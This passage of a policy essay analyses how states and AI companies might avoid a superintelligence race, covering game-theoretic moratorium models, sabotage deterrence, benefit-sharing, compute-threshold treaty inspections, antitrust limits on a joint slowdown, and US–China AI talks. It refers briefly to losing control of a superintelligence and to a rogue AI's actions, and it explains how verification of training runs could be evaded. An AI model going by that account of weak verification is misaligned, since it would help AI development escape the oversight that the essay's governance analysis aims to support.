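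They describe a government that thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it otherwise, which it considers equally bad. It therefore goes ahead. An agreement would reverse that decision if it convinced the government that the chance of China building it was below 10 per cent, which is a much easier standard to meet than certainty.

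### When a moratorium is in a state's interest

Roussel and colleagues model the same question with two states, each of which either pauses or races. Racing makes a state faster, but a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI. They set the value of a safe win at 1 and the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence at C, which can be larger than 1.

The table gives the values of C at which two evenly matched states change their behaviour, calculated from the paper's formulas. Uncertainty here means uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

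| Situation | Both race if C is below | A pause depends on trust if C is | Each pauses whatever the other does if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty | 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30 per cent, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | 5.9 |

If winning is worth $100 trillion to a state, then by the first row a pause becomes possible only if the state counts the disaster as a loss of more than about $160 trillion. That threshold rises in proportion to the prize, so the temptation to race returns if the prize grows and the feared disaster doesn't.

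Another difficulty arises when one state has a clear lead. Suppose it would win 88 per cent of the time if both paused. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses even if its rival races, because it is likely to win anyway. The laggard races because that raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. Roussel and colleagues call this case "subversion". A treaty designed only to restrain the leader would not address it.

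In the paper's equations, however, a state that pauses can still win. If both states pause, one of them builds a safe superintelligence, which is closer to a careful race than to a ban. Suppose instead that a moratorium means nobody builds it and both states get nothing. A state that secretly built it anyway, and was sure to finish first, could expect a payoff of 0.85 − 0.15 × C. It would keep to the ban only if C were above about 5.7, compared with 1.6 in the table. For a real ban to hold, states would therefore have to fear the disaster much more than the paper's figures suggest.

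Roussel and colleagues think fear is growing. They cite open letters from scientists, polls in which about 60 per cent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and government actions such as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the creation of state safety institutes. This is weak evidence of what governments will do now, since Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Two of the seven co-authors also work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the ban. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a government facing an election every four years may not act in its country's long-term interest.

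### Threats of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed restraining states without relying on trust. They expect any state that bids for AI dominance to face sabotage from its rivals, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival might start with spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run, then attack power supplies or cooling systems, and as a last resort bomb the data centre.

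Sabotage can halt a state's AI project as a regulator can halt a company's, so it doesn't lose its force as the prize grows. But a rival state, unlike a regulator, has no agreed rule to enforce. Nobody has defined how large a training run counts as a bid for dominance, so a state might strike a project that was no threat or miss one that was. The victim can also strike back. Katzke and Futerman treat the likelihood of such attacks as one of the main reasons not to race. They cite a war game about AI in which the states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader.

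The threat of sabotage is also limited to what a rival can find and damage. Destroying a data centre doesn't destroy the ideas behind the model, and a state could spread its computers over many sites. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make their limits clear and to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would not kill many civilians. Both steps need some understanding between the two sides, so sabotage looks more like a way to enforce an agreement than an alternative to one.

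Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. In an essay on 22 November he said it was hard to imagine people staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### Offering something to the states that fall behind

A state that expects to lose has the least to gain from keeping a treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty addressed this by giving countries without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology in return for agreeing not to acquire such weapons.

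Cullen O'Keefe, the lead author of the windfall clause proposal, suggested something similar in *Chips for Peace* (2024). The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep advanced chips away from countries that refused to join. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, went further and proposed that only one international project be allowed to develop the most advanced AI.

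Companies have considered sharing too. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), says the company will stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project comes close to artificial general intelligence first. The promise applies only if the other project shares OpenAI's values, and OpenAI would decide whether it does.

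If the leader shares knowledge that helps a laggard build better models, the race becomes closer and cheating becomes more rewarding. Sharing medicines, cheap access to finished models or part of the profits avoids that problem. So does sharing safety methods, unless they also help build stronger AI, as some do.

Benefits also have to be large to persuade a state that fears domination. In Tan's model, the loser needed nearly half of the prize. A discount on AI services would be worth far less than that, but it might be enough for countries with no realistic chance of winning, which could otherwise host data centres for the contenders.

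### What inspectors would have to see

The most detailed treaty text so far is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. The institute is a non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 computing operations and monitors smaller ones down to 10^22. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to move it to a site that inspectors can monitor. The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, but people could still use existing AI.

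A rough calculation shows why the draft sets its limits so low. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training might achieve 40 per cent of that. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, would occupy about 32,000 chips for 90 days and draw roughly 45 megawatts. Satellites can spot a building like that, and an electricity company would certainly know about it. A run of 10^24 operations needs only about 320 chips to finish in the same period, and these could fit in an office basement. The smaller run would take almost five years on 16 chips.

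Better algorithms further reduce the number of chips a developer needs. If they keep making each operation three times as effective every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, then in four years a developer could match today's 10^26-operation run with about 400 chips. An agreement that relied on spotting huge data centres would gradually stop working unless the parties lowered the threshold or limited research as well.

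Inspectors would have to track AI chips from the few factories that make them, visit the data centres that use them, and check what is running there. Katzke and Futerman expect satellites, whistleblowers, outside auditors and devices built into chips to back one another up. They are fairly confident that a superintelligence project could not stay hidden, but they acknowledge that training spread over many sites, or much more efficient algorithms, would make detection harder.

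Some chips have already escaped controls. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia, acknowledged to the US Senate that smugglers had moved some of its chips, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). A country can also rent computing power abroad without importing chips. A limit on the size of training runs would miss the many small experiments that make up much of AI research.

Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance often reveals too much about a country's defences. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe added that this problem is worst for technologies whose military and civilian uses look alike, and which a country uses throughout its economy and armed forces. General-purpose AI has both features. This is the sceptics' best argument, and Katzke and Futerman accept it for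 AI in general.

They make an exception for superintelligence, because nobody would be using it yet and its data centres would be recognisable as the largest. I doubt the exception holds up well in 2026. Companies are trying to reach superintelligence by developing successors to the models that write software for paying customers, and the same data centres can train the new models and run the existing ones. An inspector checking that a site was only serving customers would learn a lot about the company's business, and perhaps about its military customers.

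Two governments could agree to disclose how many chips each site holds and how much electricity it uses, which is safer than giving each other access to the models themselves. These disclosures would reveal a secret project of ordinary size, but not one clever enough to need much less computing power.

### Slowing down together without breaking the law

The leading companies have begun to ask for coordination. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps, which Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes in detail. First, independent evaluators would work inside each company with employee-level access, as bank supervisors do inside large banks. Second, companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits, such as a rule that a model able to break into computer systems must pass certain safety checks before further training. They could also limit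 computing power or the use of AI to improve AI. Third, agreements would extend to undemocratic governments and include inspections. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, employees asked for an international effort of this kind.

Evaluators don't need permission from competitors, so Anthropic committed to the first step at once. The second step runs into antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and the Supreme Court treats agreements to limit output as a typical example. If a court saw a joint slowdown as simply an agreement to limit output, the companies could not defend it by showing that it made AI safer. Holland & Knight, a law firm, thinks a court would view a joint investment in safety research much more favorably if each company remained free to choose its own speed. Amodei acknowledged that some coordination would need "government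 mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions".

Antitrust law sends price-fixers to prison, so executives could in principle face a stronger personal penalty for agreeing with rivals to slow down than for skipping a safety test. An article on the legal site Lawfare describes a coordinated pause as perhaps the most valuable thing the industry could do for safety, and as the form of cooperation most exposed to antitrust law.

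Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). They based the complaint on the companies' public statements, including Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown harms paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

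Critics of an antitrust waiver worry about more than its effect on subscribers. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the rules Amodei wants would burden new companies much more than Anthropic. It also questions whether the evaluators would be independent, since Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to be one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for a waiver a ruse. Lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have raised similar doubts, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

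The suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to slow down would greatly benefit companies that are already ahead. But a law that required every developer to slow down would avoid most of the antitrust problem, since the companies would be obeying the state. Amodei called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method. A law would also penalize companies that abandoned the slowdown, which a private pact cannot do because no court will enforce an illegal agreement.

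For now, the companies that signed the White House accord are coordinating in a legally safer way. They agreed to work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and to set minimum standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027, according to Folha de Pernambuco.

### The United States and China

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue just before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. On 25 September the White House announced a permanent dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely except that Beijing calls the subject AI. The governments planned the next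 round for November.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the agenda item closest to the shared three-month test. If both countries ran similar tests and believed each other's results, a company could no longer say that only its own side tests.

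Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Bessent said in an interview afterwards (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). In China's official account, Xi called for cooperation on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

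An incident channel could keep a rogue AI's actions from being mistaken for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't slow anyone down. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. These controls may lengthen that lead, and a longer lead reduces the temptation to skip tests. But they also give China a reason to build a chip industry that American inspectors cannot monitor.

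Trump told the summit's audience that AI needed watching, but he has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". He and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The two governments have so far announced no limits on the size of training runs and no agreement to let either side inspect the other's data centres.
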